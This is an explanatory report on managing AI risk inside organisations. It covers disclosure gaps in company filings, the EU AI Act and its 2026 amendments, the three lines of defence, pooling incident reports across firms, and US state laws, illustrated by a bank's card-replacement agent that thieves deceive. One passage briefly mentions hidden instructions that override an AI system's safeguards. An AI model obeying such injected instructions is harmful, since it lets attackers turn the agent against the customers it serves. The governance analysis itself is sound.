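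In 950 of the 1,901 cases, or 50%, the company disclosed the type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies disclosed the relevant type for 67% of system failures, in which a system breaks down, makes errors or comes under attack, but for only 2% of social system harms, such as damage to the supply of reliable information, to democratic processes or to the distribution of power. Allmendinger and colleagues also found that the undisclosed share rose with the size of the group harmed, from 41% for individuals and organisations to 53% for groups and 78% for society.

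The overall share of incidents whose risk type companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For social system harms, the share barely fell, from 99% before 2024 to 96% since.

Companies that only used an AI system had disclosed the relevant risk in advance in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for companies that supplied one. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can fail to cover risks specific to AI, such as a supplier changing the system without notice. The bank in the stolen-card case would face that risk.

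The method does not seem to explain the gap between kinds of harm. When Allmendinger and colleagues randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents, they found that 29% of social system harms would have been disclosed in advance by chance, compared with the actual 1%. The method is also lenient, since it counts a general sentence about a type of risk as disclosure. Even if it had counted a warning about any AI harm, 26% of the incidents would have remained undisclosed.

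These results fit the suspicion that companies attend first to what could cost them money. In 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents that involved failures or limitations of AI systems, the relevant passages named only the company itself as a victim. But companies write filings for investors, so filings don't reliably show which risks a company manages. A firm could spend heavily on making its hiring filter fair and not mention it, because investors would not care. It could also print a standard warning about a risk every year and do nothing to reduce it.

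Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72, possibly because a single AI failure is too small to matter to investors in such large companies. The incident databases depend on press coverage, and companies that do not file with the SEC are missing altogether. Allmendinger and colleagues observed what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them, so they cannot tell whether an undisclosed incident cost the company nothing or had a cost that it did not disclose.

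The study is better evidence about incentives than about management. Investors' interests seem to draw companies' attention to system failures, but they do very little to address harms to the public, because few members of the public can make the company pay. Allmendinger and colleagues want public authorities to impose fines that would turn such harms into financial risks for the company, which in the four-system example would mean raising s.

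### Risk classes fixed by law

A legislature can set some of a company's risk priorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service, the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and the original proposal divided those risks into unacceptable, high and limited. Software that ranks job applicants is in the high-risk class even if a failure would mostly harm applicants rather than the firm using it, so the firm cannot give it low priority for that reason alone.

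Suppliers nevertheless have a way out for some systems. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts a system that falls within one of the listed high-risk uses if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that the system must meet any one of four conditions. In recruitment, they might apply as follows:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning CVs into a table with standard columns.
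- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a recruiter's letter.
- It detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, for instance by pointing out that one recruiter has become unusually strict.
- It prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make, for instance by translating applications.

According to the law firm Freshfields, suppliers can "self-declare" that a system is not high-risk. This leaves the decision to a company that would save money by making that declaration, and the firm that buys the tool may rely on the supplier's word.

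The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, as the law firm William Fry notes. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, so a filter that scores applicants would almost certainly count. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, call for a narrow reading of the four conditions. According to Cuatrecasas, the exemption also doesn't cover part of a larger system, such as a system of AI agents, if the larger system's combined output materially influences decisions about individuals. A supplier therefore could not exempt a hiring filter by splitting it into four modules that each look minor.

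The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, did not change these conditions. It added three paragraphs to Article 6, but they concern AI in regulated products. Under the new text, for example, a component that serves only convenience or efficiency does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

A supplier that claims the exemption must still document its assessment before it puts the system on the market, show the assessment to the authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database, but it now has to enter less information there. European Union lawmakers called registration "crucial" for public accountability and described the shorter form as proportionate. Outsiders who want to know why a supplier considers its recruitment tool harmless will probably learn less from the database than they would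 have under the 2024 rules.

The amendments also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until the duties for hiring begin, how high a priority a firm gives the hiring filter depends mostly on the firm itself and on older laws, such as those against discrimination.

Fixed classes are also crude. A filter that helps a shop choose among twenty applicants is in the same class as one that screens a million people a year. The bank's card-replacement agent probably falls outside the listed high-risk uses, even though thieves might exploit it every week. Law can set minimum requirements for the uses legislators have thought of, but someone still has to rank the systems within each class and notice the dangerous ones the high-risk list misses.

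### Knowledge of context and rare disasters

The first argument for leaving much of this ranking to organisations is that their resources are limited. NIST argues that trying to remove every risk can be counterproductive, because no organisation can prevent every failure and unrealistic expectations waste resources. If the firm in the example split its two reviews equally among four systems, it might examine none of them well enough to find a fault.

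Organisations also know their own uses of AI better than legislators and suppliers do. A firm knows whether its chatbot only gives out opening hours or also handles complaints from people in debt, a use that should rank much higher on its list of risks. It can move the chatbot up the list as soon as the use changes, without waiting for a law to be amended. This argument is strongest for ordinary operational failures, which a deployer sees often and can learn from.

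An organisation may know about a risk but lack the incentive to address it. NIST acknowledges that using its framework will not by itself create the right incentives, and that effective risk management needs commitment from senior managers. For example, a firm may know that its scheduling software often disrupts workers' weekends and still review its coding assistant first.

Voluntary triage handles rare and society-wide harms less well, because an organisation may not notice them at all. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley warned NIST about this in September 2021, before the framework existed. They expected designers to overlook new, improbable or systemic events because these would seem too unlikely or outside the organisation's direct responsibility. Limited budgets and a lack of standard methods for assessing such harms would make the problem worse.

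A firm that ranks AI risks by its own expected loss can give low priority to disasters that mainly harm other people. For example, a firm with time to review only two risks might face a one-in-10,000 chance that one of its systems contributes to a disaster costing other people £500 million. The total expected loss is £50,000, which in this example puts the disaster third on the firm's list, so it would not be reviewed. If the firm is worth £10 million, bankruptcy limits its own loss to roughly that amount, however much other people lose. Its own expected loss is then about £1,000, which puts the disaster last.

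NIST's final text responds to part of the concern by naming catastrophic risk as a reason to stop, but this rule can help only after someone has recognised the risk. The Berkeley researchers wanted organisations to look for such risks by considering likely misuse as well as intended uses, and by involving people from several departments and from outside the organisation. They also doubted that a voluntary framework would be enough on its own, and suggested combining it with standards, structured audits or certification before organisations deployed AI in high-risk settings.

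One of their proposals would change the order of triage by adding a quick, easy test of how general a system is, meaning how many different tasks it could perform or be adapted to. Narrow systems would need little further assessment, while general ones would get a deeper assessment that covered more possible uses and looked further ahead. The coding assistant, for which the table lists no harm to other people, would then deserve a closer look, because a model that can write almost any program might also write one that attacks somebody else's computers.

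## Risk functions inside the organisations that use AI

A bank that has ranked its AI risks must still decide who will act on them. Banks usually divide the work among the business units that take risks, a central risk team that checks how the units manage them, and internal auditors who check both. Risk managers call this arrangement the three lines of defence. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2023) traces the first explicit mention of it to about 2003 and says it became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. In a 2021 survey that Schuett cites, 88% of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland said their organisations used it, and the share was 96% among financial institutions.

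### What each line does with a misdirected card

Schuett's account, applied to the stolen-card case, gives roughly this division:

| Group | Receives | Decides | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business unit (the card department, which runs the agent) | Call recordings, complaints, notices from the software firm | How the agent works from day to day, and what to correct | Incidents and risk estimates, to the central team and senior managers |
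| Central risk team, with legal and compliance staff | The department's estimates, incident counts and test results | Whether the department's precautions are good enough | Advice and objections to the department; a summary to the chief executive and the board's risk committee |
| Internal audit | Access to the records, staff and meetings of both groups | What to examine, and whether both groups are doing their work | Findings to the board's audit committee |

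Suppose a cardholder complains that a replacement card went to a stranger. A manager in the card department listens to the recording, finds that the AI agent accepted half-right answers, and can require a second identity check the same afternoon. The manager then tells the central risk team, whose staff ask whether other departments use the same agent, whether the loss is within the bank's risk tolerance and whether the second check works.

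Months later, internal auditors might replay a random sample of calls and find that the department had counted only the thefts that customers reported. The central team would have unknowingly relied on figures that were too low.

Schuett wants the board to receive continuing reports on the overall level of risk but sets no threshold for single incidents. The bank has to write its own, since the board does not need to hear about every stolen card. It could send a matter to the board when losses exceed the tolerance that the board approved, or when the card department rejects a warning from the central team. Internal auditors report to the board separately because most members of its audit committee are non-executive directors, who work part-time and would otherwise depend on executives for information about how well those executives manage risk.

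Schuett wrote mainly about AI companies. At a laboratory, research leads and product managers would manage the risks of their own projects. An executive such as the chief technology officer would have ultimate responsibility, preferably alone, because sharing it between two people can dilute it. A chief risk officer would be responsible for the risk management process, and internal auditors could hire outsiders to attack a model to find risks the other teams had missed.

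According to Schuett, most large technology companies in 2023 had risk and audit teams, but these focused on dangers to the company, such as lawsuits. Medium-sized laboratories usually had neither an internal audit team nor a dedicated risk team, though Schuett named OpenAI's new Preparedness team as a notable exception. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), an article for the campaign group ControlAI, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI has since dismantled that team. A bank that relies on a laboratory's risk assessments should ask who carries them out now.

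### Criticism from banking, and the replies

The three lines did not prevent past scandals and crises in banking, and much of the criticism comes from people who study banks. Schuett summarises four weaknesses that Arndorfer and Minto identified in 2015. Business units have had stronger incentives to make profits than to reduce risk. Central risk staff often work too closely with those units, and often lack the skill to challenge them. The quality of internal audit depends on the individual auditors.

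Other critics say that the arrangement costs too much and creates a false sense of security, because each group can assume that another has caught the problem. Central risk staff may also not realise that they see only what the business unit chooses to show them. In the bank case, the card department might earn bonuses for shortening calls and also choose which recordings the central team hears.

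Arndorfer and Minto proposed a fourth line, made up of regulators and external auditors who would work closely with internal audit. Defenders of the existing model reply that more lines would overcomplicate it, and that neither firms nor regulators want structural changes. Schuett accepts that the criticisms identify real shortcomings but does not think they discredit the model as a whole. In Schuett's view, AI companies should ask how to implement the model effectively rather than whether it is effective in general.

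That reply is only partly convincing. A bank can pay card managers for preventing fraud and give central staff direct access to every recording. But if every failure is blamed on poor implementation, none can count as evidence against the model. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines reduce risk. The nearest evidence covers only internal audit. A survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones. Schuett acknowledges that the case for using the model in AI companies remains theoretical.

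### Local, central and mixed arrangements

A local risk function is the group of people who manage risk where an AI system is used. A bank could leave AI risk to local functions in each department, give it to one central team, or combine the two.

Local staff know how their department uses the system and can correct it quickly. Suppose a bank's card department uses an AI agent to handle 20,000 calls a year, and a badly worded instruction from the bank makes the agent mishandle one in 500. Staff would see about 40 errors a year, or one every nine days, and could rewrite the instruction themselves. The laboratory that developed the model would probably never notice, because the fault exists only in that bank's set-up.

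A central team can compare departments and employ specialists that no single department could afford. Its staff can also object to a product without reducing their own sales figures. But central review causes delays. A committee that reviews five systems a month would need more than three years to review each of a bank's 200 systems once, and suppliers may have replaced many of the underlying models by then. The consulting firm PwC (2025) warns that committees can become a bottleneck if every AI system needs their approval.

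The three lines divide the work between local staff and a central team, which is probably the best choice for a large bank. Local staff deal with ordinary faults, while the central team sets minimum rules and reviews the most dangerous uses. The bank has to decide which changes a department may make alone. For example, the card department might be free to reword the agent's greeting but need central approval before letting the agent send cards to new addresses.

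### Who owns AI risk in practice

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that technical departments do most of this work. PwC questioned 310 American business leaders in autumn 2025, and 56% said that "first-line teams", which PwC defined as IT, engineering, data and AI teams, led their organisation's work on responsible AI. In the bank, these teams would not include the card department. In an Irish survey reported in PwC Ireland's *Responsible AI* (2026), no respondent named business units as the main owner. The people who know best how thieves talk to the agent may therefore have no formal part in managing its risks.

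The answer also depends on what kind of responsibility a survey asks about. The auditing firm Schellman asked who decides on buying AI (*New Report*, 2026). The professional association ISACA (2026) asked more than 3,400 specialists in fields such as IT audit and cybersecurity who would be ultimately responsible for harm.

| Survey | Question | Most common answers |
|---|---|---|
| PwC Ireland | Who has primary responsibility for responsible AI? | Data or AI team 28%; several functions jointly 28%; IT or engineering 21% |
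| Schellman | Who decides on buying and adopting AI? | Chief information officer or head of IT 42%; chief data or AI officer 16%; chief executive 10% |
| ISACA | Who is ultimately responsible if AI causes harm? | Board or executives 28%; do not know 20%; chief information or technology officer 18% |

The surveys covered different organisations, so they cannot show that any one firm divides responsibility in this way. If some do, an IT head could buy an agent, a data team could look after it, and the board could take the blame for a purchase it never examined. Appointing a chief AI officer does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth* (2026), a survey by the research firm Verdantix, about 48% of respondents said they had a chief AI officer, but only 4% said this officer made the final decision on major AI investments.

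The organisations behind these surveys sell advice, audits or training, so they benefit from finding gaps. Even so, ISACA's 20% is striking because its respondents work in the professions that would normally know who is responsible.

### Weak authority, borrowed evidence and missing staff

A local risk officer who reports to the head of the card department may have to ask that person to switch off a profitable agent, and central staff may only be able to advise. In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, and only 32% thought it could do so within an hour. Giving a named person outside the department a written right to suspend the agent would probably protect cardholders better than another policy document.

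Risk staff who have authority may still lack independent evidence. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 75% of surveyed financial firms were already using AI. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that outside suppliers provided a third of all uses, up from 17% in 2022, and that nearly half of the firms using AI only partially understood it. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England told a UK Parliament committee that only 34% of management felt they fully grasped the complexities of their models. A central risk team that doesn't fully understand a supplier's model may end up checking the supplier's claims against the supplier's own test results.

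Small firms may have no risk staff. In a credit union with thirty employees, one operations manager may buy the agent, run it and judge whether it is safe, and so do the work of all three lines. The credit union could hire an outside auditor, but Schuett points out that external auditors may lack context and typically assess a company at only one point in time. Larger firms can also lack staff and money. In PwC Ireland's survey, 65% of respondents said their organisation did not devote enough resources to responsible AI.

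### A fault spread over 2,000 firms

Even a well-staffed risk function inside a firm can miss a fault that is rare in each firm but common across all of them. Suppose 2,000 firms each use one agent built on the same model, each agent handles 20,000 interactions a year, and a fault in the model causes an incident once in every 100,000 interactions. Together the firms handle 40 million interactions and have about 400 incidents a year.

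Each firm can expect 20,000 / 100,000 = 0.2 incidents a year, or one every five years. If incidents occur independently, the chance that a firm has exactly k of them in a year follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events:

P(k) = 0.2ᵏ × e^(−0.2) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, with 0! equal to 1. The results, rounded, are:

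| Incidents in a year | Share of firms | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 1,637 |
| One | 16.4% | 327 |
| Two or more | 1.8% | 35 |

About 82% of firms see no incident, and most of the others see only one, which they could easily mistake for bad luck or ordinary fraud. If risk staff need three similar cases before they suspect the model, only about two of the 2,000 firms will see that many in a year.

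Each firm could test more, but this would be expensive. A firm would need about 300,000 test conversations, as many as its agent handles in fifteen years, to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. Software could simulate that many conversations, but the test would reveal the fault only if the simulated callers behaved in the way that triggers it.

Triage would not help much either. If each incident costs a customer £2,000, the total harm is £800,000 a year but averages only £400 per firm, so each firm could reasonably rank the fault near the bottom of its list.

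The fault is easier to notice when somebody combines cases from several firms. A software firm that supplies 50 of the 2,000 firms could expect ten incidents a year among its customers, with a better than 99% chance of at least three. The laboratory could notice the fault even if it heard about only one incident in ten, because it would still receive 40 reports a year, and the first three would typically arrive within a month.

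The assumption of independence suits accidental errors better than deliberate attacks. Thieves who discover the fault may use it repeatedly against one bank, whose staff would then see a cluster of incidents and react. The thieves may also tell others, in which case the estimate of 400 incidents a year would be far too low.

### Reports to developers and shared records

The simplest remedy is for deployers to report incidents to their suppliers. The bank would tell the software firm, which would look for similar cases among its customers and pass them to the laboratory. A useful report would include the model version, what the caller and the agent each did, and who was harmed. The laboratory would also have to send warnings back, or the other 1,999 firms would learn nothing from the bank's report.

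Sorting the reports would take work. If each of the 2,000 firms reported 50 suspicious conversations a year, the laboratory would receive 100,000 reports, of which at most 400 would concern this fault. Common data fields would make the reports easier to group. A presentation at a NIST workshop described ISO/IEC 25870, a planned international standard for the data that AI incident reports should contain.

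Firms also have reasons not to report. A detailed report creates evidence that the firm knew about a fault, as does the close monitoring that Reed and colleagues expect firms to avoid. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), based on an international roundtable, lists late detection and the difficulty of giving companies effective incentives to disclose incidents among the main problems with AI incidents.

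Some developers already share safety information voluntarily through exchanges run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier laboratories. These exchanges cover exploitable weaknesses in models, threats such as new methods of attack, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish this continuing exchange from the formal reports that companies send to an authority after an incident.

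The bank has no obvious place in this exchange. The Forum describes information sharing as happening among frontier developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and does not mention deployers. The laboratory could tell its competitors about the underlying weakness, but only if somebody first told it about the card thefts.

The Forum also warns against designing exchanges that accidentally trigger legal duties to report. Its members have an interest in fewer duties, but the concern is reasonable, since a company that fears an official investigation may share less. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, said at the workshop that companies already collaborate on security flaws, and that AI security is commercially simpler, though technically hard. A bank may find it easier to admit that criminals attacked its agent than to admit that the agent gave a customer bad advice.

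### What NIST's workshop left unsettled

NIST held a workshop on AI incident management on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants from government, industry, academia and elsewhere, and published the findings that autumn as Internal Report 8621. The report uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's announcement of the report, lists areas for future work that include sharing information about incidents and clarifying responsibilities across model developers, deployers and users. NIST thus treats the division of these responsibilities as unresolved, more than three years after it released its risk management framework.

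The stolen-card case shows why the roles are hard to assign. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), the workshop's opening slides, proposes dividing incidents into attacks on an AI system's security, such as hidden instructions that override its safeguards, and harm from misuse or malfunction. If the thief fed the agent such instructions, the bank's cybersecurity team would probably lead the response, following established procedures. If the agent just accepted half-right answers, the case would be a malfunction, and the card department, the software firm and the laboratory could each expect another to investigate.

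NIST plans separate guidance for the two categories. For misuse and malfunction, Raunak and Cihon propose focusing on national security and public safety, so an ordinary card theft might receive little attention. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes new American demands for immediate disclosure. These demands fall on AI developers, who may not know about an incident until a deployer tells them.

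### Combining risk registers

Within a single organisation, managers can combine cases through risk registers, which list known risks with their likelihood, likely cost and owner. NIST published a draft revision of its guidance on this subject, Special Publication 800-221, on 22 October 2026, and will accept comments until 7 December. The draft, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), explains the value of using registers from lower levels of an organisation as input to one risk profile for the whole. *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (NIST, 2026) adds that organisations should convert risks from different fields, including cybersecurity, privacy and AI, into comparable terms so that executives can decide where to spend money.

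A bank might do it as follows, with invented figures. The card department rates the risk of a deceived agent as "medium". The loans department gives its own agent three points out of five, and the staff helpdesk records only a number of incidents. Nobody can add these together, so the central team converts each into an expected yearly loss:

| Department | Incidents a year | Cost of each | Expected yearly loss |
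|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 2 | £5,000 | £10,000 |
| Loans | 0.25 | £80,000 | £20,000 |
| Staff helpdesk | 10 | £1,000 | £10,000 |

If the bank's risk committee examined only risks above £25,000 a year, it would examine none of these separately. But if the central team noticed that all three agents use the same model and give in to persistent people, it would record one risk of £40,000, which the committee would examine. Adding the averages still understates the danger, because a single bad update to the model could affect all three departments in the same week.

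The bank would have to record harm to cardholders separately, because NIST's announcement describes putting risks into financial, mission and reputational terms, which are the organisation's own concerns.

The draft covers registers within a single enterprise and would not by itself connect the 2,000 firms. Even if the firms pooled their registers, staff could enter only what they had noticed, and in a typical year 1,637 of the firms would have no incident to enter.

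## Legal duties of developers and deployers

A bank that reports a faulty AI agent to its supplier usually does so voluntarily or under a contract. Some laws now require such work and specify which company must do it. The EU AI Act places duties on each company in the supply chain. In the United States, Colorado regulates companies that build or use software for important decisions about people, while California and New York regulate developers of the most capable models.

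A company's duties under the AI Act depend on its role. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. In the stolen-card case, the laboratory is a model provider, the software firm is a system provider, and the bank is a deployer.

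The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. The stolen-card agent is probably not one, because the Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. If the bank bought a second agent from the same software firm to score loan applicants, that agent would be high-risk, because the European Commission lists credit scoring that denies people loans among the high-risk uses.

### What the software firm must do and document

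The software firm must manage the loan agent's risks for as long as the agent is in use. It must identify dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights from intended use and foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and test the result. The agent's training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. The firm must also build in automatic logging and controls that let a person override or stop the agent.

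The firm has to write technical documentation for the authorities and keep it for ten years. It also writes instructions for the bank covering the agent's purpose and accuracy, the known circumstances that create risks, and how to oversee the agent.

Before selling the agent, the firm carries out a conformity assessment, a check that the agent meets the Act's requirements. For credit-scoring or hiring software, the firm does this itself, without an outside body. It then signs a declaration and registers the agent in an EU database. After the sale, the firm must keep collecting data on how the agent performs, and correct or withdraw the agent if it does not comply. Fines for a large company can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

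### What the bank must do

Under Article 26, the bank must follow the software firm's instructions and assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee the agent. If the bank controls the agent's input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and representative. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months and tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. Employers must also inform their workers.

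If the bank has reason to think that the agent is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the supplier and the authorities and suspend the agent. Suspending it would be difficult for an organisation that, like most respondents in ISACA's poll, does not know how quickly it could halt an AI system. A bank that complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial law also satisfies the Act's duty to monitor the agent, so its existing risk functions can do the monitoring.

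Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The bank would describe how it will use the loan agent and how often, who is likely to be affected, what specific harm they could suffer, who will oversee the agent, and what the bank will do if that harm occurs, including how people can complain. It would then send the results to the authorities.

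This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance. Most private employers that buy a hiring filter do not have to make the assessment, even though the filter is also high-risk. For them, the Act requires only the supplier's assessment, and the supplier does not know who applies for jobs at a particular firm.

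### When the bank becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on all the duties of a provider in three situations, which might arise at the bank as follows:

- The bank puts its own name or trademark on the loan agent. A contract can still leave the work with the software firm.
- The bank substantially modifies the loan agent, which remains high-risk.
- The bank changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, for instance by letting the stolen-card agent decide who gets an overdraft.

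The software firm then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it still has to help the bank. The European Union's 2026 amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), specify that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. The firm doesn't have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A careful supplier of a general customer-service agent would probably put that restriction in its terms.

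### What the laboratory owes

Article 53 requires the laboratory to document how it trained and tested its model and what the tests showed, and to give this record to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the duties to document their models and to inform companies that build on them, unless the models pose systemic risk.

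The software firm receives less information than the authorities do. The Act's minimum list of what the laboratory must tell firms that build on its model includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy and the type and origin of its training data, but not the results of the laboratory's tests. The laboratory has no direct duty to the bank, because a bank that only buys a finished agent is not building a system.

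Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks across the EU, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Most of the resulting evidence goes to officials, so the public sees little of it.

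### Who reports a serious incident to whom

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If the loan agent began refusing applicants with foreign surnames, that would probably count as a breach of rights.

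The bank would have to tell the software firm immediately and then the authorities. Under Article 73, the software firm must report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred, once it has established that the agent caused the incident or probably did. It has at most 15 days, or ten if somebody has died, or two if the incident is a widespread infringement or seriously disrupts infrastructure. The period can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a bank that waits ten days before telling the software firm could leave it only five days to report.

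The 2026 amendments created a second reporting route for cases where one company provides both the model and the system. If the laboratory sold the loan agent, it would report to the AI Office, which would pass the information to the authority in the country where the laboratory or its legal representative is based. The authority in the applicants' country might hear first from the bank.

These rules would do little about the fault spread over 2,000 firms, which caused 400 incidents a year costing £2,000 each. A £2,000 loss probably isn't serious harm to property under the Act, and the agents that caused the losses might not be classed as high-risk. The firms could comply with every reporting duty without anyone learning that the incidents had a common cause.

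### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The amending regulation postponed the high-risk duties six days before the first was due to begin. The European Parliament had approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

| Duty | Start date in the 2024 Act | Start date now |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Already in force, but weaker |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
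| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

EU lawmakers blamed the postponement on delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Without the standards, companies would have had to work out for themselves what "sufficiently representative" data means. The reporting duty in Article 73 was not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems does not apply to credit scoring until December 2027. The software firm therefore probably has nothing to report under Article 73 before then.

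The AI literacy duty remains, but it is weaker. In 2024, providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff. They now have to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Lawmakers argued that the old duty did not suit all companies and burdened small ones most. The change matters more for the stolen-card agent than for the loan agent, whose overseers will still need proper training under Article 26.

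The amendments also clarified an exemption for older systems. If the software firm sells its first loan agent of a given type before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling identical ones afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, until it significantly changes the design. Agents built on frontier models change so often that most would probably lose the exemption quickly. But a firm with an old scoring program has a reason not to redesign it, even if doing so would make it fairer.

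Some changes made the Act stricter. Companies that supply a model or another part of a high-risk system already had to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and access the provider needs. The new text explicitly includes AI models in this duty and allows fines for breaching it. From 2 December 2026, it also bans systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers are responsible if they intended this use, or if it was foreseeable and they failed to take reasonable precautions against it. Deployers are responsible only if they use a system for that purpose.

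### Colorado: documents, explanations and a second look

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the old law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care and provided for annual impact assessments and risk management programmes. The new law drops the duty of care and the assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it.

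The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare or essential government services. Developers must tell deployers the system's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it, its known limitations and how people should review its output. They must also notify deployers of important updates within a reasonable time. This notice can prompt deployers to repeat their tests when a model changes, although the law does not require anyone to do so.

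The bank would have to tell loan applicants that it uses such a system. If it refused a loan, it would have 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in it. The applicant could correct false personal data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer would need the authority to overturn the decision, and would have to look at the underlying evidence and not simply accept the system's output.

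The law probably would not cover the stolen-card agent, because it excludes fraud prevention (including identity verification) and routine customer-service triage. It probably would not cover the laboratory either. A company that makes a component counts as a developer only if it designed, marketed or contracted for the component to be part of a system the law covers, and a general-purpose model has no such specific purpose.

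Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed, according to the law's official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff. A bank that wrongly refused thousands of applicants could owe a large sum, but it could avoid paying by correcting its procedures in time.

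### California and New York: the laboratories

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, regulate developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which California defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York originally defined them by computing cost but switched to a revenue test in March 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

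Both laws require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Because developers largely write their own frameworks, these laws are closer to making them keep their promises than to setting a safety standard for models.

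New York's and California's laws differ most clearly in their deadlines for reporting safety incidents, which are 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). California shortens its limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York also gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules, so a financial regulator will oversee AI laboratories even though the law does not regulate the banks that use their models.

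In a typical reportable incident, a laboratory would lose control of a model and someone would be injured as a result. Neither law requires a report about a misdirected card or an unfair loan refusal. Neither requires the bank to tell the laboratory anything, although the laboratory may learn of some incidents only from deployers.

### Federal bills and the override of state laws

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can lead to lawsuits, but it cannot repeal a state law. Overriding state laws directly would generally take an act of Congress.

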